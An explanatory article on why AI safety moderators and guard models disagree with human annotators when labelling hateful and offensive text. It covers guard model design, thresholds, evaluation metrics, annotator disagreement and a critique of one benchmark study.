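# Disagreement between AI safety moderators and human annotators on hateful and offensive text

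## What guard models and human annotators are asked to decide

Automated safety moderators are programs that label text as acceptable or harmful. Developers use them to check what users type to chatbots and what the chatbots reply, and website operators use them to screen posts. Nearly all cover hateful language, and many also cover insults. Researchers usually evaluate a moderator by counting how often its labels match the ones people have already given the same texts. The labels often differ on borderline text, where people also often disagree with each other.

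*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, distinguishes over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, from under-moderation, which leaves users exposed to abuse. It treats hate speech as discrimination against a group and toxicity as the wider class of rude or disrespectful language, whoever the target. Much of the difficulty lies in text whose wording is a poor guide to whether it is hostile. Implicit hate conveys hostility to a group through stereotype, irony or metaphor, without a slur or an open insult. Counter-speech answers or condemns hate and often quotes it, so it can look hateful. A reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted group use in a friendly or proud sense, can also look hateful.

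A guard model and human annotators can label the same post differently even when both follow their instructions. In an invented example, a comment under a news story about a march reads, "Everyone who turned up on Saturday is a pathetic loser with nothing better to do." Three annotators have to choose between hateful, offensive and normal. Two pick offensive and one picks normal, so the dataset records the comment as offensive. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a default list of fourteen harm categories for its moderator Llama Guard 4, and none covers insulting people for something they did. The Hate category covers only protected characteristics such as race, religion and disability. If the model follows the list, its output is "safe", and a researcher who counts offensive posts as unsafe will record an error.

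### Guard models

Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts, replies or posts as safe or unsafe under a written policy that defines violations. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described the design in *Llama Guard*, and later versions have kept it. The input is one block of text that starts with the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The rest of the block contains a numbered list of policy categories, with or without descriptions, then the conversation and the output format. In the current template, the first line of output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as S10 for Hate.

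A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the original Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first token the model generates determines the verdict. Before generating it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the first-token probability this way and flagging a text when its score is above a threshold. Reading only the generated word is in effect using a threshold of about one half.

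Google's ShieldGemma works in much the same way, but its prompt ends in a question, whether the text violates the stated principle, and the answer starts with "Yes" or "No". The sample code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b* keeps the model's raw values for those two tokens, $y$ for "Yes" and $n$ for "No", and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+e^{n}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-n)}}$$

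The result depends only on the gap between the two values. Equal values give 0.5, a gap of 1 in favour of "Yes" gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The result lies between 0 and 1, but a result of 0.73 does not imply that 73% of people would call the text hateful.

How the model applies the policy depends on its training. Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, generated replies with an internal Llama model, and had Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for harmful output) label both. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, three quarters of them used for training. In 1,750 cases, the prompt fell under one category covering both violence and hate. The first Llama Guard was therefore trained on the judgements of specialists at one company applying that company's categories, whereas most academic hate speech datasets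 have a quite different origin.

The team also altered some training examples so that the verdict would depend on the list of categories in the prompt. In some, it removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, it removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe", so a hateful message with the hate category deleted became an example of safe text. "Safe" therefore means that the text violates nothing on the list, which is a narrower claim than "harmless" or "inoffensive".

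The wording of the list therefore matters. The 2023 Llama Guard policy counts statements that "contain slurs" as violations and makes no exception for the speaker's own group, so on a literal reading a reclaimed slur is unsafe. The Llama Guard 4 text drops the mention of slurs. It covers content that is hateful toward people for their protected characteristics or that perpetuates negative stereotypes. Because it describes what AI models should not create, applying the default text to posts by humans stretches its scope. The guideline in Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma lists racial slurs but explicitly allows positive references to a protected group. Google also warns that the model is highly sensitive to the wording of the policy and may perform unpredictably on ambiguous or nuanced text, which includes borderline posts.

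Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds a third label to "safe" and "unsafe". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines this label, "controversial", as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The policy also puts hate speech, offensive language and insults into one category of unethical acts, so it covers the comment about the marchers. Users can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and the choice has a large effect on F1, a score that combines the share of violations a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On OpenAI's public moderation test set, the largest model scores 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. On Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, the same model scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The scores differ because the cut-off in each mode fits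 the human labels better on one dataset than on the other.

The "controversial" label marks texts on which two models disagreed, and these may not be the texts on which people disagree. The Qwen Team split the training data in half, trained one stricter and one looser model on each half, and ran them on the other half. They labelled a text "controversial" when the two models' predictions conflicted. The underlying safety labels also came largely from votes among earlier Qwen models, although these matched a human-labelled validation set with an F1 above 0.9.

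### Moderation APIs

A moderation API is a hosted service that returns a score for each category of harm, and sometimes a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI's endpoint returns a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, plus an overall flag. According to OpenAI's technical reference, the overall flag is true if any category is. Content counts as hate only if its target is defined by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful content about any other group, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment. The insult to the marchers would also fall under harassment, so a developer who checks only the hate category should see no violation, even though the overall flag might show one.

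These definitions play a different role from Llama Guard's. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier of this sort never receives the policy. It infers the policy's boundaries from thousands of examples that people labelled under that policy, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. The published definitions are best read as a description of what the labellers had in mind.

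Some of those labels did not come from a person reading a real post. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a mix of de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic text. To stop an earlier model from treating any mention of a group as hateful, OpenAI generated sentences from templates that call a subject selfish or foolish. A sentence counted as hateful if its subject was a demographic group and safe if its subject was an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised that model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

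Moderation services use thresholds to turn scores into decisions, and providers differ in what they disclose about them. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* states that the default thresholds worked best on an internal test set and that customers may set their own. In its example, a customer sets the threshold at 0.1 for both sexual content and self-harm. A request scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm, so the service blocks it for sexual content alone. With a threshold of 0.5, the service would have allowed the same request.

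OpenAI advises developers to use its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. Both companies warn that they keep upgrading the underlying models, so custom thresholds may need resetting. Two studies of "the OpenAI endpoint" may therefore have tested different systems. The current model dates from 26 September 2024, so any earlier audit tested a predecessor.

### Prompted models

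A prompted model is a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4, that a user prompts to judge a text. The user writes the policy, chooses the labels and can ask for an explanation. The model is not trained specifically for the labelling task, so the result depends heavily on how the user words the prompt. A score can also be harder to obtain, because some providers do not expose token probabilities. The researcher then gets only a label, or has to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

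Specialised training seems to give only a modest and uneven advantage, at least in the developers' own tests. Google reports an F1 of 0.821 for the middle-sized version of ShieldGemma on OpenAI's moderation test set, against 0.705 for GPT-4. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, the scores are close, at 0.694 and 0.683. Google reports F1 at the best threshold, which inflates the results of any system with an adjustable score. OpenAI compared its general model gpt-5-thinking with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of smaller models it had fine-tuned for classification. The smaller models did better when they had to apply several policies at once and match the reference label on every one, but gpt-5-thinking was marginally ahead on ToxicChat.

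The gpt-oss-safeguard models are a borderline case between the two kinds. They count as guard models because OpenAI trained them to label text, but they accept any policy a developer writes and produce a chain of reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform them, and that they are slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, then has a reasoning model judge it more closely.

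### What was on offer in December 2026

Much of the published evidence concerns older versions of guard models, so it helps to know which ones a developer could choose at the end of 2026.

- Llama Guard 4 is the version that Meta calls its latest. It has 12 billion parameters and accepts text and images, and Meta optimised it for English.
- For text, ShieldGemma still means the first generation, from 2024, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google's *ShieldGemma* describes the second generation as a model for labelling images.
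- Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and covers up to 119 languages and dialects.
- OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Its hosted moderation endpoint remains free.
- NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) appeared in June. It has 4 billion parameters, outputs safe or unsafe, and can take a custom policy and reason about it first. Its training labels came partly from people and partly from other language models acting as judges.
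- Mistral's hosted service runs on a model from March 2026, which the company lists as *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026). Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a separate classifier with 3 billion parameters that developers can download.
- PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, combines features of a guard model and an API. As Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe it, the model takes a written policy and returns a score for several categories in one pass.

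Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, will shut down its toxicity scorer, Perspective API, after 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers have used Perspective as a benchmark, and even as a stand-in for the truth about which texts are toxic. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun those studies on the live service.

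### How people produce the labels

A research team collects posts, writes instructions and recruits human annotators, often crowd workers paid a small sum per item, though some projects use students, trained staff or specialists. Several annotators, commonly three to five, label each post, usually without seeing the thread it came from or any information about its author. In a common scheme, they choose between hate, offensive and normal. Hate means an attack on people for belonging to a group, offensive means rude or insulting language that falls short of that, and normal covers the rest. The exact definitions vary by project.

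The team then combines the annotators' answers, most often by keeping the majority label. Some teams require more agreement. Inan and colleagues report that ToxicChat required at least three annotators to agree. When three annotators split between hate, offensive and normal, no label has a majority, and some projects drop the post, which removes some of the hardest cases from the dataset. The single label also hides how much the annotators disagreed.

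Comparing a guard model that has two outputs with a human labeling scheme that has three classes requires merging two of the human classes. If offensive is merged with hate, the comment about the marchers becomes a violation and "safe" is wrong, but if offensive is merged with normal, "safe" is right. When three annotators each choose a different class for a post, merging before the vote makes the post unsafe by two to one under the first choice and safe by two to one under the second.

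A few datasets recur in this research. HateXplain, from 2021, has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate, offensive or normal, named the group under attack and marked the words that led to their choice. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, from the University of California, Berkeley, annotators answered ten questions about each of roughly 40,000 comments instead of choosing one label. The questions covered topics from respect to calls for violence. A statistical model turned the answers into one continuous score and corrected for some annotators judging more harshly than others.

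Social Bias Frames covers about 45,000 posts from sources including Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Annotators said whether a post could offend, whether the offence looked deliberate and which group it concerned, and then wrote out the stereotype it implied, which makes the dataset useful for implicit hate. OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, has about 14,000 tweets. Its definition of offensive includes untargeted swearing, which few guard policies prohibit. TweetEval combines seven tweet classification tasks. Its offensive-language task is OLID, so results on the two are not independent. Its hate task concerns hostility to women and immigrants.

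### How to measure the disagreement

Suppose a moderator labels 200 posts for which annotators have already supplied a majority label.

| | Annotators: acceptable | Annotators: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System passes | 135 | 20 | 155 |
| System flags | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The 15 flagged posts that annotators found acceptable are false alarms. The false alarm rate is their share of all acceptable posts, 15 out of 150, or 10%. The 20 violations that the system passed are misses, and the miss rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Even with a low false alarm rate, a third of the flags here are wrong (15 out of 45), and that proportion would grow if violations were rarer, as they are on most platforms.

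Precision is the share of flags that are right, 30 out of 45 or 0.67. Recall is the share of violations that the system catches, 30 out of 50 or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two, and is 0.63 for the unsafe class. For the safe class, precision is 0.87, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.89. Macro F1 averages the two classes' F1 scores equally, which gives 0.76. Accuracy is 82.5%, but a system that passed every post would still reach 75%, and its macro F1 would be only 0.43. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.64 for OpenAI's moderator and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3 on a benchmark that includes hateful, offensive and biased text. The paper's own model reached 0.83, helped by training on data from the same benchmark.

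All these figures change with the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable text. If three violations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and two acceptable posts score 0.4 and 0.1, the violation scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. OpenAI and Google instead publish the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. OpenAI reports 0.79 for hate and 0.71 for threatening hate. On this measure, random guessing scores the proportion of violations in the test set, so the results are not comparable with AUC and are hard to compare across datasets.

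Krippendorff's alpha is the usual measure of agreement among annotators. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If the rows of the table were a second human annotator, the two annotators would disagree on 35 of 200 posts, or 17.5%. Together they would have given 400 labels, 95 of them "violation", and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ 36.3% of the time. Alpha would therefore be 1 − 0.175/0.363, or 0.52. That is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, even though the annotators agree on more than four posts in five, because most posts are acceptable and the two would often agree by chance.

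Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the 45 flagged posts had an average score of 0.90 but annotators called only 67% of them violations, the system would be overconfident by 23 percentage points. A system can rank posts well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score would not change the AUC, but a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing.

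## Five reasons a model and an annotator can give different labels

Accuracy and F1 show how closely a model's labels match the annotators', but not why they differ. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) points out that comparing a model's output with a human label cannot distinguish between three possibilities: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer. A guard model may also follow a different policy from the annotators, or follow the same policy but flag at a different level of severity. Several of these causes can affect the same dataset, and researchers have at least a rough test for each.

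### Different policies

A guard's score can drop sharply if it is tested on enough posts like the comment about the marchers, which annotators call offensive but Llama Guard's default policy does not cover. Suppose a guard's policy prohibits only hate, and the guard applies it to 1,000 posts without a mistake. A researcher then scores the guard against labels that count both hateful and offensive posts as unsafe.

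| | Normal | Merely offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Guard's output | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Human label after merging | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

The guard's decisions match the labels on 700 posts, so accuracy is 70%. It flags 200 of the 500 unsafe posts, a recall of 40%. All of its flags are correct, so precision is 1 and F1 for the unsafe class is 0.57. For the safe class, recall is 1, precision is 500/800 and F1 is 0.77. Macro F1 is therefore 0.67, even though the guard has not misread any posts. Machlovi and colleagues' scores for Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderator are not far below that, so on their own they are weak evidence that those systems misread posts.

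The guard's policy can also be broader than the labels. If a guard correctly applies a policy against both hate and insults but is scored against labels that mark only hate, 300 of the 800 posts labeled acceptable count as false alarms. Its accuracy and macro F1 are again 70% and 0.67.

If the dataset keeps its original classes, the quickest test is to merge them differently and score again. In the first example, counting offensive posts as safe raises accuracy to 100%. Real policies rarely match the classes this closely, and when they don't, someone has to relabel the posts under the guard's policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes relabelling nine safety datasets after direct mapping of the old labels onto shared categories introduced mismatch and noise. Three language models relabelled the texts and agreed fully on 20,133 of them, and people decided the other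 12,327. *Safety-Flag* (2026) uses a less laborious check, in which two language models from different companies relabel content under the released policy without seeing the existing labels, but those models may misread the content in the same ways as the guard.

A researcher using a prompted model can instead put the annotators' definition in the prompt. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, did this with GPT-5.6 Terra on YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. Three native speakers of the dialect had labelled each comment as sexist or not. The model raised fewer false alarms with the annotators' definition than with a gender-neutral one, but it still flagged more comments than the annotators' majority did, so the definition explained only part of the gap.

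### Different thresholds

Two systems can share a policy and rank every post in the same order, yet label some posts differently because they use different thresholds. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A post that scores 45 is unsafe under the strict and moderate settings but safe under the loose one.

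AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it helps to separate this cause from a difference in policy. If accuracy is poor but AUC is high, the threshold is probably the cause. In the policy example, AUC would also be low. If the hate-only guard gives every hateful post one high score and every other post the same low score, it cannot rank offensive posts above normal ones, and its AUC against the merged labels is 0.70, counting ties as half.

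A more direct test is to move the threshold until the system flags as many posts as the annotators do, then count the remaining mismatches. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. The crowd labelled 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5, with no threshold imposed, flagged 22%. Measured against the crowd's labels, at least 14 in every 100 comments had to be false alarms, however well Haiku ranked them. Yue and Vance therefore also asked for ratings from 0 to 100 on a sample of the comments and flagged only as many of the highest-rated ones as the crowd had labelled toxic.

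Adjusting the threshold only works if the system produces graded scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one. Moving the threshold of such a guard changes almost nothing until it reaches one of those extremes.

### Wrong human labels

Annotators sometimes click the wrong button, miss a negation or fail to recognise a coded term. For example, a tired annotator might read "I can't believe people still say immigrants are criminals", take in only the last three words and mark the post hateful. That label is wrong under the project's instructions, and the annotator would probably agree on a second look.

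*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses that second look to test whether a label is an error. Annotators give a reason for each label, and in a later round they judge the reasons, including their own. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts any reason they gave for it. The dataset is about whether one sentence follows from another. The same procedure could be used for hate speech, but annotators would have to do much more work.

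Most researchers use a simpler method and reread only the mismatches. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), the annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 supposed errors by OpenAI's o3-mini and in 13 of 31 by GPT-4o. That is a large correction, but this method can raise a model's score and never lower it. If the model and the annotator made the same mistake, the post counts as an agreement and nobody rereads it. The paper acknowledges this problem and describes such cases as probably rare. A fairer check would include some of the agreements and hide both labels from the reviewer.

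### Real differences between people

People can also read a post carefully, understand it and still disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a tweet joking that Donald Trump must love April Fools' Day, when fake news is acceptable. Three annotators called it offensive and three did not. To separate two opposed camps from a mere spread of opinion, they propose an opposition index for graded ratings:

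$$\text{index} = 2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three terms are the shares of annotators who choose the low, high and middle parts of the scale. The Trump joke scores 1, the maximum. If three of five annotators say "maybe", one says "no" and one says "yes", the index is only 0.16. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that disagreement in HateXplain is concentrated on the distinction between hateful and offensive, where the policies of guards and datasets also tend to differ.

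Real variation limits the score that any model can expect. Suppose 70% of people would call a certain post hateful, and a project picks three of them at random. The majority label is "hateful" if all three say so or if exactly two do:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If 70% of people would call a post hateful and its label is the majority vote of three annotators, a model does best by answering "hateful", which will match the label 78.4% of the time. The other 21.6% count as errors, even though the model gave the answer most people would give. With five annotators, the highest expected accuracy rises to 83.7%. If people are evenly split, it is 50% for any odd number of annotators. The highest expected accuracy for a whole dataset is the average over its posts. If half the posts were 70–30 cases with three annotators each and everyone agreed on the rest, no model's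 expected accuracy could exceed 89.2%.

On contested posts, another person's score is therefore a better standard for a model than a perfect score. A fourth annotator from the same population would match the majority label on the 70–30 post only 61.4% of the time. Yue and Vance make this comparison by drawing one of a comment's raters at random and checking that person's label against the majority of the others. A model that does about as well as the single rater may still be making mistakes, but its score alone does not reveal them.

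### Misreadings by the model

The remaining reason is ordinary model error, in which the policy gives a clear answer and the model gets it wrong. In a typical case, the model flags counter-speech because the text quotes a hateful slogan.

One way to test whether differing definitions of hate speech explain the disagreement is to change the definition and keep the text the same. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, ran two small language models on 3,728 test sentences under seven definitions, some based on platform rules and one on Croatian criminal law. Under the basic definition, Llama 3 correctly classified only 3% of the sentences that quoted hate in order to oppose it. Under the most favourable definition, it correctly classified 34%. If the definition were the main problem, one of the seven should have fixed most of these errors. However, Dragomir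 used the same reference labels for all seven, so the test is convincing only for sentences whose correct label does not depend on the definition.

The opposite test is to keep the policy and change a detail of the text that should not matter. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered acceptable, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, so human variation explains little of the increase. The threshold for flagging does not explain it either. When Yue and Vance made each of seven language models flag only as many comments as the crowd did, all seven still flagged acceptable comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

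Several models can share the same misreading, so a gap between all of them and the annotators doesn't necessarily mean that the text is ambiguous or the labels are wrong. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, finds that some mismatches disappeared when the prompt asked separately whether a comment refers to the group and whether it is negative. Others appeared in only one model. On comments about border control, however, every model variant flagged a share of comments 45 to 63 percentage points higher than the annotators did. The paper attributes this gap to the models flagging comments that combine border vocabulary with negative language, whatever the writer's stance.

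### The disagreement deconvolution

Annotators sometimes contradict themselves, so a 6–4 vote mixes firm differences of opinion with lapses and changes of mind. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) devised a way to separate the two. They define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. They aim to estimate how the primary labels divide and to score a classifier against those labels.

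The first step uses items that the same person labelled twice. If $f$ is the chance that an answer differs from the person's primary label, two answers to a yes-or-no question conflict with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a Jigsaw toxicity dataset with about 100,000 such repeat labels. They grouped comments by how divided the annotators were, since people are more likely to change their answer on a borderline comment. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, repeat answers conflicted 29.1% of the time, so $f$ is about 0.18.

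The second step removes that inconsistency from the vote. If a share $p$ of the observed labels is "toxic", the share of primary labels is

$$p^* = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f}$$

For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, the toxic share after correcting for noise, $p^*$, is about 0.65. Only a little of the 60–40 split was noise, and roughly a third of people don't consider the comment toxic. In the last step, the method draws ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and compares the classifier's single label with each.

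Gordon and colleagues scored an imaginary classifier that always outputs the majority label. Its AUC is 1.0 by the usual method but fell to 0.73 under the deconvolution. Leaving in annotators' inconsistency would have lowered it to 0.70, so most of the loss came from stable differences between people. On a task with clear answers, deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, the same kind of classifier still had an accuracy of 99.7% under the deconvolution. For a real toxicity classifier, built on a popular design from a Jigsaw competition, AUC dropped from 0.97 to 0.73 and recall from 0.83 to 0.50.

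These scores are out of date as a measure of moderators, because the real classifier was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and Gordon and colleagues tested no guard model. The ceiling comes from the labels, though, so it would also apply to a current model scored on the same comments in the same way. The LSTM's AUC almost reached the ceiling, but its precision was 0.51, compared with 0.77 for the imaginary classifier, so human disagreement cannot explain many of its false alarms.

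The size of the correction is also uncertain. A second estimate of inconsistency, meant for datasets without repeat labels, gave an AUC ceiling of 0.81 instead of 0.73. In a check on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, the method closed only about a third of the gap between the AUC from single answers and the AUC from people's most frequent answers. It also gives every annotator equal weight, which Gordon and colleagues concede disadvantages minorities.

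### Is there a single correct label?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that there is "no single objective truth" about what is hateful, but that a project can still have correct labels if it decides what the labels are for. Descriptive annotation asks people what they believe, so disagreement is part of the result. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a written rule, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that it has a gap.

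Their experiment suggests that the rule has to be detailed. They split 60 annotators into three groups and gave all of them the same 200 tweets. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which corrects for chance, much as Krippendorff's alpha does), was 0.20 when annotators gave their personal opinion, 0.15 when they had a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 when they had full guidelines. Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar effect in a political science task, where clearer instructions raised agreement among three human coders from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent language models also agreed more with the humans, although two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

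This makes a fairly good case that a label can be correct relative to a policy, which is what a filter needs, but it does not settle whose policy to use. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), an article about the deconvolution, warns that people given precise definitions may suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) object that majority voting overrides the labels of minority groups, and propose that developers state whose judgements a classifier should follow. No rule covers every case. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that even experts applying criminal law can disagree, but that some messages are clearly hateful and others clearly benign.

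Those clear cases matter because a developer who can attribute any mismatch to a legitimate difference of opinion never has to admit an error. Nakamura and colleagues come close to inviting this when they argue that disagreement with a human coder should not automatically count against the model. They are right about contested texts, but their argument does not excuse a model that contradicts everyone.

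To account for disagreement among annotators, researchers usually score unanimous items separately. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) did this for systems from a competition on offensive language and found that F1 rose with human agreement. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the annotators' labels were wrong on 30–45% of the contested comments, but also on 9–23% of the unanimous ones. Disagreement within the panel cannot explain the errors on unanimous comments. For instance, GPT-5.6 Terra repeatedly flagged religious advice about women's dress that all three annotators considered acceptable.

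Unanimity among three people is still fairly weak evidence. They may share a culture, and readers elsewhere might well call some of that advice sexist. They may also agree by chance. If a post divides the public 70–30, three random annotators will give it the same label 37% of the time, and in about one in fourteen of those cases the label will be the minority's. Ten annotators would all agree on such a post less than 3% of the time. Gordon and colleagues also warn against dropping the contested posts altogether, because users will keep writing them and a deployed filter will have to classify each one.

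## Comparisons of guard models with existing human-labelled datasets

The easiest way to test a guard model against human judgement is to take datasets that people have already labelled, relabel each class as safe or unsafe, and count the matches. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten datasets, tested three existing moderators on the combined data, and trained a fourth, SafePhi, which outperformed them all. The paper concluded that current moderators handle machine-written hate speech well but fail on what people write. Some of these failures are plain errors, but much of the gap seems to come from how the paper relabelled the classes.

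### How ten datasets became one

The merged collection has about 263,000 texts, a tenth of them held back for testing. The table covers the 236,738 training texts, 46% of which are unsafe.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Texts | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments sorted by emotion | 48,823 | 0% |
| Slur corpus | Reddit comments containing slurs | 36,050 | 98.2% |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media and hate site posts | 36,017 | 48.7% |
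| Measuring Hate Speech | Social media comments | 35,649 | 26.3% |
| Hate Offensive | Tweets | 35,014 | 83.3% |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab posts | 18,167 | 70.2% |
| Call Me Sexist, But | Social media posts | 12,176 | 13.4% |
| Stormfront | Sentences from a white supremacist forum | 9,750 | 11.1% |
| Peace and Violence | Tweets about protests | 2,822 | 35.0% |
| Occupy Wall Street | Tweets about protests | 2,270 | 6.3% |

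The team labelled both hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain and Hate Offensive as unsafe. It labelled comments from Measuring Hate Speech as unsafe if their continuous hate score was above 0.5. It also labelled sexist posts and protest tweets about the use of force as unsafe. GoEmotions supplied only safe texts, because the team held that anger or disapproval is not harmful unless it is tied to a protected group.

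The slur corpus is the oddest case because the texts counted as unsafe include comments that use a slur without insulting anyone, and even comments where the word has an unrelated, innocent meaning (one of the slurs is also short for a car's transmission). A moderator that interpreted such a comment correctly would label it safe and be marked wrong.

Another problem is that a model trained on this collection can gain a lot from learning to recognise each source, an advantage that moderators trained on other data don't have. On the counts in the table, a program that flagged every text from the slur corpus, Hate Offensive and HateXplain, and passed every text from the other seven datasets, would match 194,069 of the 236,738 labels (82%), with a macro F1 of 0.81. None of the three existing moderators did as well on the test set. Nobody has shown that SafePhi works this way.

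### The scores

The moderators were Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Google's ShieldGemma. The paper describes the original version of Llama Guard, which was built on Llama 2. SafePhi is Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, fine-tuned for about one pass through the merged training data. The table gives macro F1 on the merged test set and five other test sets.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | ShieldGemma | SafePhi |
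|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged test set | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| HateCheck | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| OffensiveLang | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TweetEval, offensive | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| OLID | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On GPT-HateCheck, a set of test sentences written by a language model, Llama Guard and OpenAI averaged about 0.92, and ShieldGemma reached 0.74. The difference between that 0.92 and the scores on the merged set and OLID is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion. TweetEval's offensive-language task uses data from OLID, so the last two rows shouldn't count as separate failures. Machlovi and colleagues also tested the moderators on TweetEval's sentiment task, where none scored above 0.49. That task involves classifying the emotional tone of tweets, which a safety policy doesn't cover.

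ShieldGemma's low F1 is weak evidence of how well the model detects hate speech, because it is at least partly due to a prompt format that does not suit the model. When the prompt contained several policies, the model's probability scores were all below 0.3, and some were close to zero. The scores were more sensible when the prompt contained one policy at a time.

Within the merged set, the moderators did worst on HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech, the slur corpus and the protest tweets, with F1 scores as low as 0.45. The paper attributes these low scores to sarcasm, cultural references and implied meaning. It attributes ShieldGemma's score of 0.98 on GoEmotions to the overtly emotional language of the comments. A simpler explanation is that every GoEmotions text is labelled safe, so a moderator that rarely flags anything will do very well.

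The slur corpus has the reverse problem, with 654 safe comments against 35,396 unsafe ones, so a low F1 for the safe class is almost guaranteed. Even a moderator that passed all the safe comments and only a tenth of the unsafe ones would score 0.27, because five out of six of the comments it passed would be unsafe.

### What the sample items look like

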